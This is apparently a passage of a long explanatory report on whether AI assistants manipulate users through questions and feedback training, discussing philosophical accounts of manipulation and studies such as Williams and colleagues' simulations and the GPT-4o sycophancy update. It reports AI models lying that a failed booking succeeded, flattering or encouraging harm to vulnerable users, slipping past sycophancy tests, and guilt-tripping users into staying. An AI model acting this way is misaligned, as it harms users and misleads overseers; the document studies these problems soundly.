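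In a much larger Google DeepMind evaluation, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. They discussed the decision with an assistant that secretly favoured one fund, then divided the money again. Afterwards they could stake a small bonus on their choice. Other participants discussed a public policy or a choice between two food supplements.

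The researchers compared two versions of the assistant, both with the same kind of secret goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. They gave the other no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments and talked to no assistant, so comparing it with the other groups measures what a conversation adds to reading those arguments.

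The assistant had a substantial effect in finance, where more people changed their beliefs and more staked their bonus after using either version than after reading cards. The effects were weaker for public policy and weakest for supplements, where the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so a company that tests an assistant in one country learns little about its influence in another.

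Trying harder to manipulate people did not reliably make the assistant more influential. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses from the version that tried harder contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version, yet the two did not differ significantly in their influence on people. Beliefs changed less in conversations where the assistant appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the assistant may have turned to fear when a participant was already resisting. The more manipulative version's instructions did make some difference on other topics, leading to more strengthened beliefs in finance and more reversed preferences about supplements.

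A company therefore has to judge an assistant's influence by measuring what users believe and do, not by scanning its messages for pushy language. This applies even more when the assistant steers people with questions, because "Would you like to sit outside?" contains none of the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted.

### Separating questions from arguments

In both experiments, the assistant argued for something. It could offer facts, reasons and warnings, and it may also have asked questions, but neither study measured what the questions contributed. Facts may account for much of the effect. Akbulut and colleagues cite two earlier sets of large experiments on political persuasion in which AI systems changed people's minds mainly by presenting relevant information. An assistant that asks "Elegant or informal?" presents none, so the finance results cannot serve as an estimate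 of the effect of such questions.

The survey experiments have the opposite limitation, because they isolate the effect of a question but the pollster does nothing with the answer. Research on the question-behaviour effect measures what people go on to do, but it mostly compares asking about an action with not asking. That comparison doesn't show which of several questions to ask, which is what the assistant's owner wants to know.

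A direct test, which could be quite small, would give everyone the same restaurants and descriptions and vary only the assistant's questions and their order. The researchers would record where people went and how much they enjoyed it, and compare the results with those of people who chose from the full list. If diners judge "something else" by the average of the other restaurants, people whose assistant opens with "The bistro, or something else?" should end up at the bistro more often than people who see all the names at once.

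## When does steering by questions become manipulation?

How far a question steers someone doesn't determine whether the steering is wrong. A nurse may change a patient's life by asking whether he has thought about giving up smoking, and few people would object. But most people would call it manipulation if a shop assistant asked a nervous customer whether he really wants to look cheap at his own wedding, even though the question may sell only one extra tie.

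People usually use the word "manipulation" for influence that wrongs someone, but philosophers disagree about what the wrong is. Robert Noggle, who has proposed accounts of his own, surveys the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which he revised in March 2026. The accounts are easier to compare on examples. Suppose a woman is looking for a restaurant, and her assistant asks one of these questions:

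- The budget question: "How much would you like to spend?" The assistant needs the answer before it can recommend anything.
- The bistro question: "Shall I book the bistro with the lovely terrace?" The bistro pays the company for each booking, the assistant doesn't mention this, and the trattoria would suit her better.
- The teaser: "There's one dish there that most people never hear about. Want to know which?" The assistant has already booked the table and answered everything she asked.
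- The personal question: "Have your evenings been a bit quiet lately?" This also comes after the booking. The company earns more from longer conversations, and lonely users stay longer when the assistant asks about their lives.

Suppose, for now, that someone at the company chose each question and knew what it would do.

### What the wrong might be

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects a person's decision by exploiting some weakness in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it even if she tried. Persuasion and coercion differ because both are done openly.

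The personal question fits this account well, because it exploits the woman's loneliness and she can't easily discover why the assistant asked it. The bistro question fits too, if she doesn't know about the payment and tends to accept whatever she is offered first. The teaser is a doubtful case, because many people recognise it as bait.

Open manipulation is a problem for this account, because nagging and guilt trips hide nothing. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the examples of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies and a company that makes subscriptions tiresome to cancel. Buyers may know exactly why the house smells of cookies and still want it more. Susser and colleagues reply that people who tempt or guilt others openly have usually tried to hide it and failed. That may be true of the estate agent, but the company doesn't need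 to hide its cancellation process, which works even on customers who understand it.

Klenk also points out that someone has to specify what must be hidden: the purpose of the influence, the psychological mechanism, or the way the influence came about. The choice matters a great deal for a trained assistant, because hardly anyone can trace how training produced a particular question. If hiding how the influence came about is enough, even the budget question counts as hidden, and it differs from the personal question only in that it doesn't exploit a weakness.

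Another group of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. If "bypass" means this, almost no conversation is manipulative, since the woman reads each question, thinks and replies. If it only means that something other than a reason affects her thinking, the account counts far too much as manipulation, including graphic pictures of diseased lungs and wearing a suit to a job interview.

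The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, avoids both problems by holding that a manipulator uses the target's reasoning against her. This is close to what happens in Banchio and colleagues' model, where the questions can steer the user only because she compares the groups of restaurants sensibly at every step.

On the trickery account, which Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or too much attention to something unimportant. The bistro question is trickery if the company wants her to think about the terrace on a night when it is going to rain. The teaser is trickery if the dish turns out to be onion soup, and the personal question is trickery if the company wants her to take it for concern.

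Nagging doesn't have to trick anyone, so other philosophers also count pressure as manipulation when it makes refusing harder but still leaves the person a real choice. Their standard example is a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. One polite question puts little pressure on a diner, but a new teaser every time she tries to leave would amount to nagging. In 2025 Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make mistakes. Under pressure, the mistake is to act against one's own better judgement, as when a woman means to close the app and get dressed but stays another twenty minutes. Philosophers still dispute whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

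Klenk looks instead at why the influencer chose a particular method. On his account, influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. He calls this indifference. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he dropped his earlier term, "carelessness", because it suggested laziness, whereas manipulators often plan with great care.

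He also suggests a test, which compares what the assistant said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The budget question would stay the same. Instead of asking the bistro question, the assistant would have described the bistro and the trattoria, including the payment. It would have named the special dish in its original answer and had no reason to ask about her evenings.

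| Question | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bistro | Yes, if she doesn't know about the payment | Only in the loose sense | Yes, if it is meant to make the terrace seem more important than it is | No | Yes |
| Teaser | Doubtful, since the bait is easy to notice | Only in the loose sense | Yes, if the dish is nothing special | Only if repeated | Yes |
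| Personal | Yes | Only in the loose sense | Yes, if it is meant to pass for concern | Only if refusing feels rude | Yes |

Klenk's account is the only one that classes the last three questions as manipulation unconditionally, but it may be too broad. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye warmly because users responded to warm goodbyes with heart reactions. A goodbye reveals no reasons, yet calling it manipulation seems harsh. The job applicant's suit raises the same problem, since he chose it for its effect. Klenk acknowledges that his view risks counting every generative AI system as manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

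It seems more sensible to treat indifference as a warning sign. If a company can't explain a question by something the user would want to know or do, it owes her another justification. The case against the question is much stronger when it also exploits a weakness she doesn't know the company has noticed. The personal question does this, so it is the worst of the four.

### When nobody planned it

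A company may never choose to ask a personal question. If it rewards longer conversations, the assistant may try many ways of continuing them during training and learn to ask about quiet evenings because lonely users reply. (Experiments would be needed to show whether training on users' reactions has this effect.) The woman receives the same question and stays just as long. But Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires an intention, as do most versions of the trickery account, so these two would no longer count the personal question as manipulation, simply because nobody at the company had thought of it.

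In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever gets people to buy, vote or stay. He lists several possible responses. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that it does and the algorithm therefore manipulates nobody. One could also say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense of the word, or blame the designer for not taking enough care to prevent this.

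The designer's lack of care seems the most useful thing to examine, because we can judge it without settling what goes on inside a machine. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even between people, a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. A company meets that description if it rewards its assistant for the time people spend with it and never checks how the assistant gets them to stay. Klenk's similar example is a website owner who uses software that tests several designs and automatically installs the winner. The owner only wanted more sales, but the winning design may work by tricking customers.

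Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, set out four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation by AI systems differ.

| Dimension | What it means | The personal question |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour increases the system's reward in training | Present, if longer conversations earn more reward |
| Intent | The behaviour fits a process of reasoning or planning towards some objective | Unclear without further tests |
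| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | High, unless the company explains why the assistant asks |
| Harm | The person is worse off than she would have been | Depends on what she would have done that evening |

None of the four gives an easy definition of manipulation. An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee that training will produce manipulative behaviour, and such behaviour could also arise by chance without one. To judge harm, we have to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Without the conversation, the woman might have spent the evening with her sister, or she might have watched three hours of bad television. Her state before the conversation isn't a reliable baseline, since people change anyway, often for the better.

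Intent is the hardest of the four to measure. Carroll and colleagues include it to separate systematic behaviour from accidents, such as a single manipulative question that a system asks while trying out random responses. Under one definition they discuss, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and none was better according to its own goals and model of the world. This is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can look up either one directly.

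They also mention a definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A company could test its assistant against this definition by training two copies on simulated users. In one simulation, lonely users would stay longer after a personal question, and in the other they would leave. If only the first copy learned to ask such questions, the company would know that it had learned them because they prolonged conversations.

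Even then, the assistant might be following a habit it learned in training rather than planning during the conversation. To test this, the company could tell the trained assistant that a user will leave after two more messages whatever happens. If the assistant then stopped asking personal questions, it would appear to be taking their effect into account, although the new instruction might have changed its behaviour for some other reason.

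Behaviour can therefore provide some evidence of intent, but only across many conversations in which someone varies the conditions. A diner can't tell what the company wants from the single question "Would you like to sit outside?" Only the company can easily run these experiments, so a company that hasn't tried is harder to excuse. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, however the question of intent is resolved.

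### Every conversation has to start somewhere

A company could object that its assistant must ask something first, and that diners will think about whatever it asks about, whether price or style. No order is neutral, so it seems unfair to blame the company for the one it uses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, in much the same way. A doctor describing an operation has to say how many patients survive or how many die, and a doctor who gives both figures still has to put one first.

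The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to the argument that some influence is inevitable. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He sees a rival for the job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, an assistant has to open with some question, but the company doesn't have to reward whichever opening sells the most tables at the bistro.

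Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, also doubts that influence is as inevitable as Sunstein claims. He argues that reliable framing effects are hard to find, so many ways of putting a choice lead to roughly the same result. The Gallup experiments partly support him, since most found no clear effect. Koralus adds that a choice can have a structure without anyone having designed it, as many old towns grew without a planner. But those towns grew in response to the needs of thousands of residents, while a trained assistant learns its questions from a reward that its owner picked.

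A company can justify the order of its questions by giving a reason that the user would accept. It might ask about price first because price rules out the most restaurants, or begin with "What matters to you tonight?" because people know their own priorities. Few users would accept that a question comes first because it makes people stay four minutes longer. If there are only three restaurants, the assistant can name them all, as in the earlier example, where this led both the woman and the man to the trattoria they liked best. If no order is better for the user, the company can choose one at random. The questions will still steer some people, but not systematically towards whoever pays.

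Influence can be manipulative even when its purpose is good. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria which puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, because it relies on a bias they don't notice, though they add that the benefit might justify it. A city whose restaurant assistant quietly steered people towards salads would plausibly be manipulating them too. It would have to show that the benefit justified the manipulation, and that telling people about the salads wouldn't achieve a similar result.

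### Which preferences should judge the result?

So far, the assistant has steered the woman's choices without changing her tastes. But questions can also change what people want. Suppose she finds the personal question intrusive at first, but after a month of similar questions she looks forward to them, talks to the assistant every evening and gives it top ratings. The assistant has then treated her well by her present standards but badly by her original ones.

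Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. In ordinary training, a fixed reward function R scores each step of a conversation. They let it depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her beliefs, moods and preferences and which the assistant's actions can change. A developer then has to decide whose scores to add up:

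real-time score = R(step 1, judged by θ₁) + R(step 2, judged by θ₂) + …

initial score = R(step 1, judged by θ₀) + R(step 2, judged by θ₀) + …

The real-time score rates each step by what the person wants at that step, and the initial score rates every step by what she wanted at the start. Each can recommend something terrible. In the paper's main example, a system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them. Bob doesn't want to see them at first, so the first one scores −100. Once he believes them he wants more, and each further one scores 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving him alone. A system that maximises the real-time score will therefore convert him, and it gains more from doing so the longer it expects to interact with him.

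The initial score protects this Bob, since he would always vote against the conspiracy theories. But if Bob starts out as a believer, the system will keep feeding him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient valued when he first arrived. If he approved of unhealthy ways of thinking then, the chatbot will encourage them, although he might have questioned them later.

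A developer can't tell from the numbers alone which of Bob's states of mind to trust. The same numbers could describe a man who can't stand raw fish until an assistant talks him into a single sushi dinner, after which he loves it. Most people would be glad for him, so the fact that the system created the believing Bob isn't enough reason to discount him.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found serious flaws in all of them. Some encourage influence that people wouldn't want, and others are so cautious that the system would often do nothing. One of the cautious objectives accepts a policy only if every version of the person, including every version the system could bring about, would consider it at least as good as inaction. Under this rule, an assistant could hardly suggest sushi to anyone who might end up disliking it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes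 the result as a collapse into triviality.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues' earlier paper has a more practical idea, which is to ask people how they would like to behave in future. A company could ask the woman how much time she would like to spend with the assistant next month, and ask her later whether she approves of how her habits have changed. If she wanted the change beforehand and still approves afterwards, she has little to complain about. Her later approval alone is weaker evidence, because the company helped to produce it. But the man who learned to love sushi would also have said no beforehand, so a developer can't simply ignore later approval. How the change happened also matters, and the man changed his mind by tasting the fish and finding that he had been wrong about it.

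### Two standards for good influence

If the process matters most, researchers can compare assistants with a process that people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefing papers, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. The organisers measure opinions before and after. Two people can accept the result as a fair standard without agreeing on which way opinion should move.

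The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each one of twelve topics and one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, while the others talked to it about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who discussed their topic said that doing so changed their views.

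Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after these conversations as it had in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues found no such relationship among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the issues, not just using a chatbot, probably produced it. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary models with no instructions to persuade.

But the polls had brought Republicans and Democrats closer together, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the conversations did not, possibly because the models told people what they wanted to hear. The study didn't test this explanation. Participants rated some models as much more accurate and enjoyable than others, but the models' effects on opinion were very similar. User ratings, which companies often train on, may therefore be a poor measure of how an assistant influences people.

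The benchmark has several limits, most of which Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. All the participants were American, old polls go out of date, and someone has to choose what goes into the briefing papers. A model could do better than a poll by giving people a fact that the experts left out, and the benchmark would penalize it. The researchers warn developers not to train models towards the benchmark, because a model might move opinion in the same direction by different means.

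An average can also hide how an assistant's questions steer individual users. If the assistant pushed half of its users too far one way and half too far the other, the average could still match the deliberative poll. There is also no such poll for a personal choice like where one woman should have dinner. A company could run a small equivalent by giving some diners the full list of restaurants, independent reviews and time to think, then checking whether the assistant's users choose similar places.

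Koralus proposes a standard that applies to one person at a time: an assistant should use questions to support the user's own inquiry. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the important questions about a subject but doesn't try to persuade her of the tutor's own view. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "relating to questions"). A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering any of an appropriate range of further questions.

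He gives an example from food delivery. A man in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would make the same choice if he thought about it longer. Then the app asks, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" Worried about missing out, he orders what's popular instead. Nothing in the question is false, but he would abandon his new choice if he were asked a few more questions about what he wants from a meal.

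The restaurant assistant's budget question passes this test easily. A booking that follows from the bistro question fails if the woman would cancel after asking who pays for the suggestion or whether it is going to rain. The teaser fails if she would wish she had left once someone reminded her of the time. The personal question is less clear, because she might decide on reflection that she enjoys the company, but she would have to decide that knowing why the assistant asks.

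Koralus accepts that a question can be as full of empty rhetoric as a speech, and that nobody can settle for good which range of questions is appropriate. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, doesn't have to consider whether better friends are at another table. But choosing the range gives an assistant much of its power, and even a tutor's own opinions affect which questions a student hears. Koralus therefore wants users to own and control these sets of questions.

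His proposal outlines a design but does not test it on users, and the design would need to limit the number of questions as well as their kind. He wants assistants to keep the mental effort small, but a company that earns money from long conversations has a reason to decide that many questions are appropriate. It could keep asking the woman about her dinner until it was too late to eat out, and describe every question as support for her own inquiry.

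## Does training on users' reactions produce manipulation, and can it be prevented?

In simulations, training on users' reactions produces manipulation within a few rounds, and a model can learn to mislead only the small group of users who reward it for doing so. Real products have shown milder versions of the problem, such as flattery and needless goodbyes, but outsiders can rarely tell whether training on reactions caused a particular behavior. Researchers have tried several remedies, some of which reduce the harm while others only make it harder to detect.

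### When changing the user pays

An assistant trained on users' reactions can raise its reward by serving people better or by changing what they feel, believe or notice. A thumbs-up for a restaurant recommendation produces the same reward whether the restaurant suits the user or the assistant praised her taste, left out a bad review, or falsely told her that a table was waiting.

Feedback is gameable if a system can obtain it by harming or misleading the user. A few easily misled users among thousands of sensible ones wouldn't matter if the assistant had to treat everyone alike, but they can matter if it can tailor its advice to each user. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, and 20 of them like to hear that their worst ideas are good. Sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 60% of all users. Bad advice that flatters the user gets one from 90% of the 20, but from only 10% of the other 980.

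| Policy | Thumbs-up from the 20 | Thumbs-up from the 980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| Flattery for everyone | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Flattery for the 20 only | 18 | 588 | 606 |

The assistant gets the highest total by flattering only the 20, provided it can tell who they are. The company would see its approval rate rise from 60.0% to 60.6% and would probably consider that an improvement.

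### Training a model on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed demonstration that training can produce a harmful policy like this one. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to reply more as it had in the highest-rated conversations and less as it had in the lowest-rated ones. They used 128,000 different conversation openings in four settings.

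| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encouragement | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | A ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the failure | To lie, discourage the trip or change the subject |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
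| Politics | An answer to a question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers because their method explores only by random sampling, so a harmful reply has to occur by chance before a good rating can reinforce it.

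The booking setting matters most for an assistant that asks questions. Simulated users tended to give a bad rating when the model mentioned the error, so it learned not to. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through, sometimes it cast doubt on the trip by asking things like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", and sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book, for instance by asking the user for more information. It had learned to ask such questions because they postpone the bad rating that admitting the error would bring. A traveller asked at that moment whether she preferred a morning flight would take it for an ordinary clarifying question.

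In the therapy setting, the researchers then gave only some users backgrounds implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these vulnerable users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background didn't describe them as gullible, so it could work from other cues. Williams and colleagues gave the model those cues, but an assistant that chooses its own questions might learn to ask for them with harmless-sounding questions such as "Do you usually decide these things by yourself?"

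Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The researchers also had one trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, so someone looking for an admission of manipulation would seldom have found one. However, written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced a reply, so it is weak evidence of intent.

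### From simulated users to real ones

This experiment shows that if some users approve of harmful replies, and the model can recognise those users, training can teach it to pick them out and exploit them. It doesn't measure how many real users are like that. The researchers chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour and set up the simulated users to reward it. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who take the harmful action go on to have a good experience. They did not test real people, which would have been expensive and, with vulnerable patients, hard to defend ethically.

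Several models in Google's Gemma 2 family, including one over three times as large as the Llama model, also became more harmful after the same training. When Williams and colleagues rewarded the model over up to ten steps instead of one or two, its behaviour didn't become much worse. But that training was unstable, so the result is poor evidence that longer conversations are safe.

Other studies have tested parts of the argument on real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study of human raters in which training taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. In Han and colleagues' test at Meta, the reward for hearts taught the chatbot to say goodbye too often, made its tone more "positive and bubbly" and lowered its scores for helpfulness and safety. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the reward almost certainly caused these changes. A needless "Bye!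 Sending Love!" is far less harmful than encouraging drug use, but the model learned it in the same way, by repeating what users rewarded.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for more serious cases, in which the conversation could leave users with false beliefs, hand their moral judgements to the assistant, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked "what should I say" and received complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

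In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained on these ratings would reward some conversations in which people gave up their own judgement. But ratings were lower than average where there was evidence that a user's values or actions had been distorted. Some people who had sent messages written by the assistant regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues leave open whether people simply like to defer. The people who rate conversations may also not be typical.

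### The update that users liked

The best-documented case in a major product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations seems to have contributed in some cases too. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe a test that removed only the ratings. The case therefore supports the idea that user ratings encourage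 flattery, but less firmly than Meta's experiment does for hearts.

The case mainly shows how a company can miss the problem. The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the automated tests and the A/B test instead of their impressions.

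OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

An A/B test that counts thumbs-ups can't catch a model that has learned to collect them, because the test measures the same thing the training rewarded. Han and colleagues recommend a check with a similar weakness. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the changes their heart predictor forecast had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in real hearts, so they suggest using it to block the release of any version it predicts will receive fewer hearts. They warn that the predictor mainly captures a positive tone. Used alone, it would have approved the needless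 goodbyes, but they want it used alongside other checks for accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle changes.

### Replies that keep people talking

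Flattery can earn an assistant a good rating, but a company that rewards it for the time users spend with it needs them to stay. Many users signal that they are about to leave by saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

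They then tested six popular companion apps, which offer a character to talk to as a friend or partner. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the character, and said goodbye. The researchers judged whether the character's reply to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there. PolyBuzz did so in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never did. The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish.

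To see whether such answers work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six answers, after which they could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Answer to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 |
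| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 |
| The chatbot pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 |

The most effective answer was a teaser, which worked by making people curious. None of the answers worked by making the conversation more enjoyable. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had carried on after one of the five manipulative answers. In about three quarters, the person said again that they wanted to go. Many stayed to be polite, and one reassured the chatbot with "You have been more than enough".

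The participants were paid, though, and the app told them when to say goodbye, so someone who had decided to leave might be harder to keep. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticise it to others. These effects were strongest when the language was needy or coercive. A company that rewarded both long conversations and return visits would therefore have more reason to keep the teaser than the needy language.

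Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied much longer relationships. They obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, and used a language model to label the content. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot implied that it was conscious, the rest was on average more than 50% longer.

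These are correlations, and the causation could run in either direction. A chatbot's declaration of love may keep someone talking, but a person already in love with a chatbot will also talk to it for longer. Users often took the lead, and the chatbot became much more likely to express romantic interest just after the user had. All 19 logs also come from people who came to harm, so we can't use them to estimate how often such conversations end well.

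### Was the habit trained?

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some companion apps "actively exploit" the moment when users say goodbye. But their test recorded only what the apps wrote, so it can't establish the cause. A company could have rewarded longer conversations in training or instructed the character to be clingy. On some apps, users write the characters. Language models also learn from human writing, in which people often protest when someone they love leaves. Flourish showed none of this behaviour, which suggests that a company can avoid it, but Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways to isolate the reason.

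To show that training on users' reactions caused a habit, researchers must compare versions of a model that differ only in the reward, as Han and colleagues did. Williams and colleagues compared the same model before and after training. Outsiders can't make either comparison with a commercial product because they see only the finished model.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't explain what caused the teasers that the company reduced in ChatGPT in March 2026. OpenAI had launched the model, GPT-5.3 Instant, 13 days earlier, and wrote then that it "directly reflects user feedback" on matters such as tone and conversational flow. That could mean that ratings served as a reward in training, or only that employees read complaints and acted on them. The teasers are also consistent with OpenAI's statement that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, since a model could learn to write them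 if people gave higher ratings to answers that end with an offer.

Lists of bad design can blur this distinction. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes 37 "dark patterns", which are design choices that deceive or manipulate users. The patterns involve personal data, misleading information, engagement, emotional attachment and money. The report compares follow-up questions and teasers to infinite scrolling on social media, because each answer leads to another and the conversation never reaches a natural end.

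Joshi and colleagues compiled the list from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, choosing patterns that could apply to chatbots. They illustrate many of the patterns with real products, but some are only possibilities. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* describes the work less cautiously, as a study of how chatbots "prey on people's emotions".

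One of the 37 patterns is targeting users when they are vulnerable. Joshi and colleagues have no evidence that any company does this deliberately, but they warn that a system optimised for engagement could end up doing it anyway. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a model learned to single out vulnerable users, although it was rewarded for approval rather than time spent. Joshi and colleagues count a pattern as dark whether or not anyone intended it. That makes sense for protecting users, but it means that finding a pattern in a product doesn't show how it got there.

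### Rewarding something else

The most direct remedy is to give users' reactions less weight. When Han and colleagues gave the heart reward a third of the weight it had in their most heavily trained version, hearts rose by 9.7% instead of 28%, and helpfulness fell by much less. But safety fell by about the same amount in both versions.

A developer can also have paid raters judge the answers instead of users. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate a given answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't target a rater who is lonely. But Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that posed more risk to the user's own judgement.

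For an assistant that asks questions, a better alternative is to reward it for finding out what a simulated user wanted from the start, as CIGAsk and IntentRL do. Using simulated users does not by itself prevent manipulation. Williams and colleagues used them too, but rewarded their model for approval, which it could influence.

Another idea is to ask for the rating later. If an assistant falsely claims to have booked a table, a user may thank it at once, but she won't after standing outside a full restaurant. Sharma and colleagues found lower ratings where users' values or actions had already been distorted, which suggests that ratings given in hindsight do carry information. But a later rating only catches a deception that the user has discovered. If the assistant had asked whether she really wanted to go out in the rain, she might have stayed at home, never learned that the booking had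 failed, and even been grateful to the assistant.

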